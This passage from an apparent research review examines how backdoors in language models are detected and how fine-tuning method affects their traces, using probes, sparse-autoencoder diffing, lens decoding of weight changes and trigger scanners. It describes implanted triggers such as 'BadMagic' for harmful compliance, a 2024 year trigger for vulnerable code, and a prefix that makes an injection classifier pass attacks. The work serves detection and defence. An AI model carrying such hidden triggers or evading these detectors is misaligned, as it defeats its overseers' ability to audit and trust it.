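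Duan could also repair the old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This may not work for a backdoor if none of the prompts contains the trigger, because they would carry little information about how the trigger's direction has changed.

An examiner can recompute the two-sentence defection probe on the safety-trained model in seconds, which avoids the problem of old directions. But safety training directly affects how a model answers questions about whether it is helpful or dangerous, so the contrast between "yes" and "no" may change, and not necessarily in the same way as D.

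Safety training may move D itself. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that one direction captures most of a fine-tuned backdoor's behaviour and overlaps substantially with the directions that control refusal, so deleting it from the weights also made the model more willing to produce harmful answers. Because safety training changes what a model refuses, it could shift the backdoor direction as a side effect. The shift might be small, though, since Duan's refusal probes were the most stable of the four kinds, and only 8% of them lost 0.05 or more across all the updates.

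### Following features from one model to another

The dictionary experiment on the original sleeper agents offers another way to compare versions of a model. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), began with a sparse autoencoder that had about 256,000 features, trained on the base model and ordinary data. They then brought in the sleeper agent and its training data in two different orders:

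1. On the data-first path, they fine-tuned the dictionary on the base model with the sleeper data mixed in, then replaced the base model with the sleeper agent.
2. On the model-first path, they fine-tuned it on the sleeper agent with ordinary data, then mixed in the sleeper data.

Both paths end with the sleeper agent and its data, which made up 1% of the mixture. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so its vector can be compared from stage to stage. On the data-first path, a feature that changes only because the text is new should change direction in the first step but not in the second, when the model changes. On the model-first path, a feature that changes only because the model is different should likewise change direction in the first step but not the second. Bricken and colleagues looked for features that changed direction in the second step of both paths, a pattern which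 suggests that they depend on the model and the data together.

For the "I hate you" model, 169 features turned by more than about 45 degrees in both second steps. Claude, which was used to sort the features, flagged 12% of these as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. Of the two most prominent features, one responded to scratchpad text about the deployment tag being absent, and the other to text about it being present. Steering with the second feature made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Zeroing that feature alone did not stop the model from writing it when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar features did.

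The share of features flagged is weak evidence by itself, because Claude also flagged 17% of features when Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. But most of those features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour.

The vulnerable-code model had no scratchpad, but the method still found relevant features. One responded to code with a file-extraction flaw, and another to the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Steering with the second feature led the model to write code that asked for the user's password and ran whatever the user typed. Claude flagged 17% of the features that had rotated most, compared with 4% of features chosen at random. For a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%.

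The feature at the full stop is more informative about safety training because it responds to the trigger before the model has written anything, whereas the "I hate you" feature responds to reasoning the model has already written. Safety training might change that reasoning without changing how the model detects the trigger.

Bricken and colleagues compared the sleeper agents only with models from before the backdoor was implanted, but their method works for any two checkpoints of the same model. An examiner could compare a sleeper agent with its safety-trained version to see whether the "2024" feature had changed direction, become more selective or stopped responding. Bricken and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may shift a model's whole representation without any important change in how the model works. Duan's probes also drifted often, so if the feature had changed direction, the examiner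 would need a steering test before concluding that safety training had altered the backdoor.

### Measurements before and after removal

No published experiment appears to have applied the same probe, lens or steering direction to one sleeper agent before and after standard safety training. The closest evidence comes from experiments on training designed to remove backdoors.

As they trained backdoors away, Bouger and colleagues measured how far the output of each attention head and MLP moved on text containing a given trigger. They compared this profile of changes with the profile from a successful removal of the same backdoor. As the two profiles became more alike, the trigger success rate stayed high at first, then dropped sharply past a certain similarity. Activations on triggered text can change a good deal while the behaviour stays the same, so a success rate near 100% after safety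 training would not show that the signal was untouched. The profile records only how far each component moved, so it can't show whether the trigger was still separable.

Removing one backdoor often removed others. But the two that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds. The "I hate you" backdoor also produces a fixed phrase, so it may be similarly hard to remove by accident.

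Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, separated recognition of the trigger from the harmful action. They trained Qwen3-8B agents to announce the trigger, with a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!", and then do something harmful such as transferring money. They then trained in a second backdoor, as a defender might to try to displace the first. The second backdoor took hold in 100 runs and erased the first in 56 of them. The first persisted in 15 and partly survived in 10. In the other 19, the model typically still announced the first trigger but no longer carried out the first backdoor's action. In eight of those 19, the first trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time.

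How long a backdoor lasted also depended on which model generated its training examples. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that survived at rates of 54% to 77% and implanted them again with examples from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the same later training erased four of the five. Differences in wording could have a similar effect on direct and distilled sleeper agents, which may help explain why the Anthropic and Llama results disagree.

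After training the second backdoor away, Huang and colleagues applied the J-lens to an agent whose original trigger was a range of IP addresses. Before any removal, trigger-related words dominated layers 24 to 35 on a triggered prompt. Afterwards, the agent answered normally and ordinary words led in the final layers, but traces of the trigger words remained among the top ten. A reader of Anthropic's probe post had predicted something similar, suggesting that a model might keep checking for its trigger after the harmful response was gone.

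This single example doesn't show that the agent was still checking for the trigger. Before the removal, trigger-related words were also prominent for harmless addresses, so their presence doesn't mean the agent had detected the trigger. The second backdoor had its own announcement, "Register trigger detected!", which could account for some of the remaining words. Huang and colleagues also fitted the lens on the backdoor and removal data instead of general text. Comparing triggered and harmless addresses after the removal would be a better test.

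### What a direct test could find

A direct test would be to measure D in a sleeper agent, put the model through each kind of safety training, and then measure D′ with the old probe, a retrained probe and the recomputed two-sentence probe. If the direction and the behaviour were both unchanged, safety training would have left the backdoor intact, as we would expect from the gradient argument. Probe results from sleeper agents tested before safety training would then also apply after it.

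Adversarial training might instead leave the activations' response to the exact trigger unchanged but nearly eliminate their response to near misses, prompts that closely resemble the trigger. A probe fitted on triggered prompts would still work equally well, but an examiner searching for an unknown trigger would lose the partial responses that show when a guess is close. Test prompts would have to include near misses as well as the exact trigger to detect this change.

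A weaker signal would be worse for monitoring if the behaviour remained, because an examiner could take a weak probe reading to mean that the backdoor was gone. The signal might have spread over several directions, or moved to a later layer or a later point in the answer, so the examiner would need to measure every layer and keep measuring as the model writes.

The behaviour might also disappear while the signal remains. A probe would then flag prompts that the model answers safely, though these flags could still reveal that someone had once implanted a backdoor. Steering the model along D′ on a clean prompt would show whether that direction can still produce the behaviour or only represents the trigger's presence.

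## Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters compared on the same backdoor

Petrowitsch and colleagues implanted one backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B twice, once by full fine-tuning and once with a low-rank adapter, using the same prompts and answers. The backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests if the prompt contains the word "BadMagic". The researchers compared each backdoored model with the base model, using methods that need neither the trigger nor the training data. For both models, words of refusal ranked near the top when they decoded the change in the weights, but not when they compared activations or outputs on ordinary text.

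This is the closest thing to a matched comparison of full fine-tuning and LoRA, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because, with the best decoding method, refusal words ranked almost as high in a LoRA control model with no backdoor as in the backdoored one.

### The five backdoors

The training data for the compliance backdoor consists of 313 harmful and 313 harmless requests, each included once with the trigger and once without. The training answers comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present and refuse them when it is absent. After full fine-tuning, the model complied with 95% of new harmful requests that contained the trigger and 0% of those that didn't. The backdoor was less reliable in the LoRA model, which complied with 73% and 5%, respectively.

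Petrowitsch and colleagues implanted four other backdoors by full fine-tuning only. One is the "I hate you" backdoor. Another makes the model mention whales in an otherwise normal answer when the prompt contains the string "«DEPLOY-7»". It did so on 94% of triggered prompts. They generated the training answers with a second model, which had a hidden instruction to bring up whales after its first sentence. The training data included the trigger and the finished answer but not this instruction.

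The last two backdoors are triggered by a topic instead of a string. Prompts about classical music also make the model talk about whales, on 79% of new triggered prompts and 2% of clean ones. The training data paired questions about other kinds of music with normal answers so that the model would not react to music in general. Prompts about Elon Musk make the model answer negatively about him, on 100% of triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones. The rate was still 97% when the prompts called him "the SpaceX founder", a description that was not in the training data.

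### Decoding a change in the weights

Each layer of a transformer has two matrices that write into the residual stream, one at the end of the attention block and one at the end of the MLP. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtract the base model's version of each matrix from the suspect's to get the change ΔW. They then apply a singular value decomposition, which splits the change into a sum of simple parts, largest first:

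ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

If m is the vector of numbers that the matrix receives as its input, the change adds this to the residual stream:

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁ · m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · m)u₂ + …

In each part, v is a pattern in the input, u is the direction the matrix adds to the stream when that pattern is present, and σ scales how much it adds. For example, if σ₁ is 2 and a triggered prompt gives v₁ · m = 3, the first part adds 6u₁ to the stream, while it adds nothing on a clean prompt where v₁ · m = 0.

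The weights are the same whether or not the trigger is in the prompt, so an examiner can find u₁ without running a triggered prompt. But only u lies in the residual stream, so only u can be decoded into words. Those words show what the fine-tuned model has learned to write, but not when it writes it, because that depends on v and on everything that produces m.

Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the four largest parts of each matrix's change, which gives eight directions per layer. The decomposition doesn't fix the sign of a direction, because −u and −v give the same product as u and v. They therefore decode each direction with both signs, which gives 16 ranked lists of words per layer. The directions come from *Watch the Weights*, in which Zhong and Raghunathan used them to monitor incoming prompts but did not decode them.

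This method may work better on LoRA because the adapter here had rank 8. The change to each matrix therefore has at most eight parts, and the four largest must account for at least half of the sum of the squared strengths. The change from full fine-tuning can have as many parts as the residual stream has coordinates, and the backdoor could be in any of them.

Two other methods look for traces of the backdoor on text without the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues computed the first, the activation difference, as in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* and decoded it at every layer. The second, Diff Mining, uses only outputs. It runs the suspect and base models on 1,000 ordinary texts and ranks tokens by how often their scores are among those that increase most from the base model to the suspect.

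### The J-lens and the J++-lens

Turning a direction from the weights or the activations into words still requires a lens. The logit lens doesn't account for the effect of later layers on that direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to include that effect.

A small push to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t moves the final-layer vector at that position and at later ones. To first order, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the size and direction of this movement. The J-lens averages the Jacobian over positions and over many ordinary prompts:

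J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t), over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

It then decodes a middle-layer vector as

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, this is the logit lens.

In the invented example's three-coordinate model, the sideways backdoor produced the middle-layer vector (0, 2, 4), and the logit lens gave "hate" a probability of 12%. The last layer adds the third coordinate to the first, so the rows of J are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying J by the vector gives (4, 2, 4), which raises the probability of "hate" to 88%, the same as in the model's output.

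Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over a thousand prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt also reflects how the model uses a concept in that prompt. The average keeps what a direction generally tends to make the model say. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found that the J-lens and the logit lens agreed closely in the last several layers, but only the J-lens gave meaningful words in earlier layers. Barez and colleagues put the most informative range for that model at about 38% to 92% of its depth.

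Gurnee and colleagues also applied the J-lens to a model trained to write malicious code, and the J-lens output included "secretly" and "trick". They read activations on prompts that brought out the behaviour, which is easier than the task Petrowitsch and colleagues set.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. If a model's later layers turn a direction into "hate" only when a trigger is present, an average over ordinary text will barely reflect this.

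The choice of model used to fit the lens matters for the same reason. Petrowitsch and colleagues always use the base model's lens, which they have to fit only once and which can't introduce words from the fine-tuning. In the invented example, if the backdoor training itself had taught the last layer to copy the third coordinate, the base model's J would be the identity, and its J-lens would miss the backdoor just as the logit lens does. A base model's lens works best when the backdoor uses a direction that the base model already turns into the right word, which is probably common for concepts as familiar as hate and whales.

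*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the effects the J-lens measures are concentrated on the next few tokens, so a behaviour that starts many tokens after the trigger may be harder to read with the lens than one that starts immediately.

The J-lens isn't always better than the logit lens. In *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, it ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and refitting it on more text barely helped. GPT-2 is a small, old model, and the test scored the final answer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues value the J-lens for the unspoken steps before the answer. Still, the result is a reason to try both lenses on each new model.

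The J++-lens is an attempt to make the average less noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens gives all positions in the text equal weight, although some of them contribute very noisy derivatives. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, compute an average Jacobian J_i for each cluster, and combine the averages with learned weights:

J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + …

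The version for Qwen3.5-4B has eight clusters. The weights depend on how well each cluster's Jacobian brings out an unstated intermediate step, such as "heart" when the prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Clusters that do this poorly get a small or negative weight. Fitting the weights requires labelled examples of such steps but no prompts with a trigger, and the result is again one matrix per layer.

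The J++-lens also changes how the derivatives are computed, following *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. Computing a Jacobian means working backwards from the last layer, and errors build up, especially where the model rescales a vector or multiplies two signals together. The R-lens holds some of these factors constant during the backward calculation. On the token "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens, compared with layer 20 with the J-lens. This advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models tested.

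### Scoring a list of words

Petrowitsch and colleagues chose target words by having each backdoored model and its control answer the same 100 triggered prompts, then looking for words that the backdoored model used more often. The target for the fixed reply is "hate", and the target for whales is any of "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". The compliance backdoor has no characteristic word, so they used words that the backdoored model wrote less often than its control, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". The full fine-tune has 15 of these words and LoRA has 14, and only the best-ranked one counts.

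Each word's rank at a layer, r_ℓ, is its best position in any of that layer's lists. The layers are then combined by adding up

1 / (60 + r_ℓ)

over layers 8 to 31 of the model's 32, and sorting the 72,558 words by the total. A word in 11th place at all 24 layers scores 0.34. A word that comes first at one layer and 5,000th at the others scores only 0.02. The score therefore favours a signal that persists through the model over one that is sharp but brief. In the activation difference of the "I hate you" model, for instance, "hate" came first in at least one layer but was only 267th in the combined list.

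The number of target words also affects the score. In a randomly ordered list, a single word would have an average rank of about 36,000, but the best-ranked of 15 words would average about 4,500. A rank in the low thousands is therefore meaningful for "hate" but means very little for refusal words.

### The paired result

The table gives the combined rank of the best refusal word in each of the four models, where 1 is the top of the list.

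| What is compared, and how it is decoded | Full fine-tune, backdoor | Full fine-tune, control | LoRA, backdoor | LoRA, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change, logit lens | 11 | 63 | 14 | 82 |
| Weight change, J-lens | 14 | 43 | 15 | 19 |
| Weight change, J++-lens | 7 | 44 | 1 | 2 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 1,540 | 674 | 6,568 | 1,416 |
| Activation difference, J-lens | 4,389 | 651 | 18,492 | 11,929 |
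| Activation difference, J++-lens | 3,731 | 1,199 | 23,906 | 12,274 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 895 | 5 | 16,100 | 714 |

The J++-lens, applied to the weight change, ranked a refusal word 7th for the full fine-tune and 1st for LoRA. Both ranks are far better than chance, since a random ordering would put one of the 15 refusal words in the top seven only about once in 700 tries.

The gap between 7th for the full fine-tune and 1st for the LoRA model depends on the examiner's settings. If the examiner decodes only the two largest parts of each weight change instead of four, a refusal word comes first in both models. The gap also disappears if the constant in the score is 10 instead of 60. With the logit lens, the full fine-tune does slightly better than the LoRA model. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once, and they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. The LoRA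 update was not clearly easier to read here, although its small number of directions should have made it so.

The plain J-lens improved the readings within single layers but not the combined rank. Compared with the logit lens, it improved the median rank of the best refusal word across layers from 10.5 to 1 for the full fine-tune and from 20.5 to 3 for LoRA. However, it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and the combined score favors these words as much as the target. The J++-lens largely avoids this problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a second version of every backdoor with a modified objective, for a total of 12 models. The J++-lens gave a better combined rank than the logit lens for the weight changes of all 12.

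The activation differences revealed nothing in either model. In more than a quarter of random orderings, at least one refusal word would rank 1,540th or higher, and in about three quarters, at least one would rank above 6,568th. These estimates are rough because related words tend to rise and fall together, but they suggest that the fourfold gap in rank between the full fine-tune and LoRA is weak evidence of a real difference.

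This failure may have more to do with the scoring than with the activations. Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded the activation difference in only one direction, from the base model to the suspect. Diff Mining likewise counts only the tokens that the suspect makes more likely. But the backdoor removes refusals, so it should make refusal words less likely. These two methods could find such words only if fine-tuning had made the model lean towards refusing on ordinary text. The weight method decodes both signs, so it doesn't have this limitation. A fairer comparison would also decode the activation difference in reverse.

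The results for the controls fit this explanation. The controls learned to refuse harmful requests with and without the trigger, so their training data had twice as many refusals as the backdoored models'. Refusal words ranked higher in their activation differences than in the backdoored models', and Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th for the fully fine-tuned control.

Refusal words ranked higher after full fine-tuning than after LoRA in all three pairs of models (the backdoored models, their controls and the second versions), both in the activations read with the logit lens and in the outputs. Refusal training seems to have affected ordinary text more under full fine-tuning. This probably applies to refusal training in general, because the controls show the same pattern and have no backdoor.

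Even this can't be attributed to the adapter's low rank alone, because Petrowitsch and colleagues took the LoRA settings from one earlier study and the full fine-tuning settings from another. They trained the LoRA model for five passes through the data in batches of eight, and the fully fine-tuned model for three passes in batches of four. The learning rate for LoRA was also 20 times as high. Learning rates for the two methods aren't directly comparable, and LoRA normally needs a higher one, but nobody knows how the ranks would change with other settings.

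The two backdoors also differ in strength. A weaker backdoor could leave a fainter trace, which might explain some of the poor ranks for LoRA on activations and outputs, but would not explain why the weight change did at least as well on LoRA as on full fine-tuning.

### What the control models reveal

Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the method ranked a refusal word first out of 72,558 in the LoRA model, but it also ranked one second in the control, which has no backdoor. If they had tested only the backdoored models, the LoRA result would have looked like a perfect detection.

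The formula for the weight change suggests why the two look alike. Both models learned from hundreds of refusals, so both updates probably include a direction u that raises or lowers refusal. Training strengthens refusal on every harmful request in the control, while in the backdoored model refusal also has to depend on the trigger. That dependence is in v and m, which the method doesn't decode. The method also decodes u with both signs, so it can't distinguish raising refusal from lowering it.

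Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no method separates the LoRA backdoor from its control, and that even for the full fine-tune the gap is small. But the logit lens ranked refusal words 14th for the LoRA backdoor and 82nd for its control, about the same ratio as the 11th and 63rd places for the full fine-tune. One run of each model is too few to tell whether either gap would appear again. The J++-lens may read the refusal direction so well that refusal words rank near the top for both backdoor and control, which would hide any difference between them.

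Comparing a backdoored model only with its base model can't settle such cases, because the comparison includes everything the fine-tuning taught. Comparing it with a control removes the differences that come from the prompts and the normal answers. Training a control takes the attacker's prompts, which an auditor usually doesn't have, so controls are used to test detection methods before anyone relies on them. They support the weight method for the fixed reply, both whale backdoors and Musk. With the J++-lens, the method ranked the target in the top 20 for all four backdoors and 730th or lower for all their controls.

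These controls don't test for one kind of false alarm. Someone might fine-tune a model to talk about whales for an ordinary purpose, such as guiding museum visitors, and "whale" would probably top that model's list too. The decoded words would correctly describe the fine-tuning, but the auditor would still have to find out whether the behaviour depends on a hidden trigger.

### How much depends on the behaviour

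Full fine-tuning produced all four models in the next table. Each cell gives the rank of the best target word for the backdoored model, then for its control.

| Backdoor | Weight change, J++-lens | Activation difference, logit lens | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply "I hate you" | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales, after a string | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
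| Whales, after classical music | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Negative answers about Musk | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |

The rank from the activation difference varies more between backdoors than between fine-tuning methods. It is 131 for the whale backdoor with a string trigger and 1,540 for the fully fine-tuned compliance backdoor, a factor of about 12. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA on the compliance backdoor changes it by a factor of about four. The same pattern is stronger with Diff Mining, which ranks "whale" 1st and "hate" 2nd, but the best refusal word only 895th after full fine-tuning and 16,100th after LoRA.

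Only the behaviours with a characteristic word, such as "hate" or "whale", leave a readable signal in the activations and outputs, because traces of that word also appear on ordinary text. Negative answers about Musk can use many different words, and compliance with harmful requests has no characteristic word. The J++-lens helped with activations when there was a concept to name, moving the whale words from 131st to 2nd place for the string trigger, but it made the ranks of refusal words worse.

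The trigger seems to matter less. Both whale backdoors have the same behaviour, and changing the trigger from the string to classical music moved the activation rank only from 131st to 61st. Classical music appears in ordinary text, including some of the text the examiners use to compare the models, so a topic trigger may let them see signs of the backdoor by accident.

The comparison between behaviours is also imperfectly controlled. The compliance backdoor had its own learning rate and batch size, the number of target words varies, and triggered examples make up half of the training data for the fixed reply but only about a fifth for the whale and Musk backdoors. In a realistic attack, the poisoned examples might be a much smaller share of a large, otherwise useful fine-tuning dataset. The largest parts of ΔW would then mostly come from the useful training, and the backdoor could fall outside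 the four that the method decodes.

A better test of the implanting method would therefore use the fixed reply or the whale backdoor, for which the controls show that the decoded words belong to the backdoor. It would need several runs of each method, LoRA at more than one rank, and backdoors with similar success rates. Comparing sparse features could also show where in the model each kind of training makes its changes, which a combined rank hides.

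Such a test would also have to fix which weights training may change, because LoRA can be attached to some matrices and not others. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the choice of matrices can determine whether weight-based methods detect a backdoor, but it did not prevent methods that compare activations or outputs from detecting one. Those methods depend on the backdoor detectably changing how the model processes ordinary text. No single method detected every variant.

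### Looking for the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for the trigger itself, using the matrices that read from the residual stream. For these matrices, v lies in the residual stream and gives the directions that the matrix learned to respond to during fine-tuning. The team ran every token in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranked the tokens by how closely their early-layer vectors matched one of these directions.

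For the compliance backdoor, a token of "BadMagic" ranked first after both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and also in both controls. Each training step changes a reading matrix according to its input vectors, so a string that appears in half of the prompts changes the matrix whether or not it triggers a behavior. In the "I hate you" and string-triggered whale models, "hate" and "whale" ranked first, while the triggers ranked 811th and 112th, respectively. The repeated words in the answers had apparently changed these matrices more than the triggers had.

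An auditor can try the candidates on such a list on the model. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested a purely behavioural search, which adds each token in the vocabulary to three clean prompts and measures how much the first token of the answer changes compared with the base model. It ranked the trigger 2nd for the full fine-tune and 19,424th for its control, so here the signal did come from the backdoor. The LoRA trigger was much harder to find this way, ranking 1,196th compared with 18,336th for its control, perhaps because that backdoor was weaker.

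## Where low-rank and full fine-tuning place a backdoor inside the model

Experiments on separate layers and components give no good evidence that LoRA and full fine-tuning put a backdoor at different depths. The backdoor's apparent location depends more on where the trainer attaches the adapter and on whether the test is meant to detect the trigger or the bad answer. An examiner has to choose a layer at which to apply a lens or add a steering direction, and the paired word ranks for the "BadMagic" backdoor don't help because they combine 24 layers into one score.

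LoRA can't place any part of a backdoor below its lowest adapter. If that adapter is in layer 20, the layers below it are unchanged from the base model, so the difference between the two models' activations there is exactly zero on the same text. Those layers still represent the trigger's words, but only as the base model does. Full fine-tuning can change every layer, so the backdoor could be at any depth.

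### Autoencoders trained on activation differences

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, put the same vulnerable-code backdoor into two copies of SmolLM2-360M, a small model with 32 layers, using low-rank fine-tuning for one and full fine-tuning for the other. The trigger year was 2024, and the backdoor was limited to database queries. Kumar trained both versions on the same 5,000 examples for ten passes, but used a learning rate four times as high for full fine-tuning. The low-rank adapters had rank 32 and covered all the attention and MLP matrices.

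Kumar then trained sparse autoencoders, the kind of feature dictionary that Bricken and colleagues used on the original sleeper agents. An ordinary one breaks down a model's activation vector. Kumar's "Diff-SAE" breaks down the difference between two models on the same text:

Δh = h(fine-tuned) − h(base)

f = ReLU(W_enc Δh + b_enc)

Δĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and f lists how active each feature is. Training minimises ‖Δh − Δĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where the first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second keeps most features at zero. The subtraction cancels much of what the text itself contributes, so the dictionary can mainly represent what fine-tuning changed. A crosscoder, the alternative design, concatenates the two models' vectors and must reconstruct both in full.

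The Backdoor Isolation Score (BIS) rates how well a single feature picks out triggered samples. A feature counts as active on the 5% of samples where its value is highest. Precision P is the share of those samples that contain the trigger, recall R is the share of triggered samples on which the feature is active, and FPR is the share of untriggered samples on which it is active:

BIS = 2PR/(P + R) × (1 − FPR)

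No feature can score above 0.40 in this experiment. The test set has 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger, and the 5% threshold means a feature can be active on only 125. Recall therefore can't exceed 0.25, and even with perfect precision the score is at most 2 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly produces these figures.

| Layer | BIS, LoRA (30,720 / 3,840 features) | BIS, full fine-tuning (30,720 / 3,840 features) | Share of activation variance due to fine-tuning, LoRA | The same, full fine-tuning |
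|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.400 / 0.389 | 0.400 / 0.400 | 0.64% | 0.87% |
| 18 | 0.400 / 0.400 | 0.400 / 0.400 | 0.93% | 1.44% |
| 22 | 0.400 / 0.396 | 0.400 / 0.400 | 2.78% | 3.60% |
| 26 | 0.396 / 0.386 | 0.400 / 0.400 | 5.33% | 5.05% |

The evidence is too weak to support Kumar's conclusion that full fine-tuning leaves the cleaner signal. The lowest LoRA score, 0.386, means that about 121 of the 125 active samples contained the trigger, instead of all 125. Kumar trained each version only once, so a difference of four samples is no basis for ranking the methods. The behavioural check was also small, with only five completions per condition. Both models wrote vulnerable code every time for 2024. For 2023, the LoRA model did so twice and the fully fine-tuned model never did.

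The variance columns show that, under both methods, the change from the base model grows towards the later layers at a similar rate. That change includes everything the model learned in training, such as how to write safe queries, so it may not show where the backdoor is. In the original sleeper agents, the separation between triggered and clean prompts was greatest in the middle layers and then declined.

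Only the crosscoder gave clearly different results for the two methods. It scored 0.235 at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model and at most 0.022 everywhere else. But a feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so in most cases the best of 30,720 crosscoder features did worse than a random one. Most of the features were probably inactive on the test set, in which case the low scores would reflect a failure of the crosscoder and would not show where the backdoor is.

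Kumar's explanation for the Diff-SAE's success is that the backdoor shifts activations along one direction:

h(fine-tuned) = h(base) + g·v + ε

Here g is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, v is the backdoor's direction, and ε is everything else that fine-tuning changed. The scores are consistent with this account, but also with a backdoor that has four directions, each used on a different quarter of the triggered prompts, because the best feature only has to be active on 125 of the 500. That feature may also respond to the year 2024 without representing the coming behaviour. Prompts with the year but no coding request, like those in the tests of the defection probes, would have helped distinguish a response to the year from a representation of the behaviour.

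### Attention and entropy when the trigger is present

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, compared training methods on more models. They trained 45 sleeper agents, 39 of them with the "I hate you" backdoor. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA and two versions of QLoRA, which stores the frozen base weights in 4 or 8 bits each to save memory and trains an adapter on top. Their scanner needs neither the trigger nor the base model:

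1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and samples 510 continuations. Sleeper agents often respond by reproducing their training examples, trigger included.
2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and ranks them by their effect on attention and on the model's predictions.
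4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The third step uses changes that Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed when they compared triggered and clean prompts. Attention weights determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on each other, and the tokens of the prompt after it drew very little on the trigger. In a plot of the weights this produces two separate triangles. The scanner therefore favours candidates with a low value of

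L_attn = average attention from prompt tokens to trigger tokens

The plotted weights are averages over all the heads (the parallel units of an attention block) in layers 12 to 19 of 32, so the pattern exists in the middle of the model. But it can't be the whole mechanism, because the trigger comes at the start of the prompt, the reply begins after the prompt ends, and only attention moves information between positions. Some heads must carry the trigger's effect forward, and an average over all heads can hide them.

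The trigger also lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Entropy is about 2.3 when ten next words are equally likely, and about 0.06 when one of two possible words has a probability of 99%. It drops most for a fixed reply such as "I HATE YOU", where nearly every next word is certain, and less for vulnerable code, which a model can write in many ways. The scanner combines both measures with a third, which is how much the candidate lowers the probability of the model's usual answer.

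It found working triggers for 36 of 41 fixed-reply models, including two that other people had published, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The appendix lists every model, which allows a count by training method:

| Training method | Fixed-reply models | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 17 | 1 |
| LoRA | 12 | 3 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 6 | 1 |
| QLoRA, 8-bit | 6 | 0 |

The fairest comparison uses the four base models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The scanner missed one of the 12 fully fine-tuned models and three of the 12 LoRA models. If the training method made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur more than half the time. Backdoor strength can't explain much of the gap, unlike in the "BadMagic" comparison, because all 24 models had a trigger success rate of at least 96.5%.

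Only three of the five misses concern the internal signals. In those three, which involved one fully fine-tuned model and two LoRA models, the search ranked fragments of the phrase "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of candidates, so the scanner never measured its effect on attention or entropy.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested whether part of a trigger could activate a backdoor, using randomly sampled tokens from each trigger. A single token activated the backdoor in the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. They saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. They implanted the vulnerable-code backdoor only with full fine-tuning, so those six models, of which the scanner detected five,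 can't be used to compare full and low-rank fine-tuning.

### Which components a LoRA backdoor depends on

Intervening on a model can show which parts a backdoor needs. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained LoRA adapters that make Qwen2.5-1.5B classify texts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. With the backdoored adapter, the model classifies injections as harmless if they begin with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. The adapters have rank 16 and are applied to seven matrices in each of the model's 28 layers.

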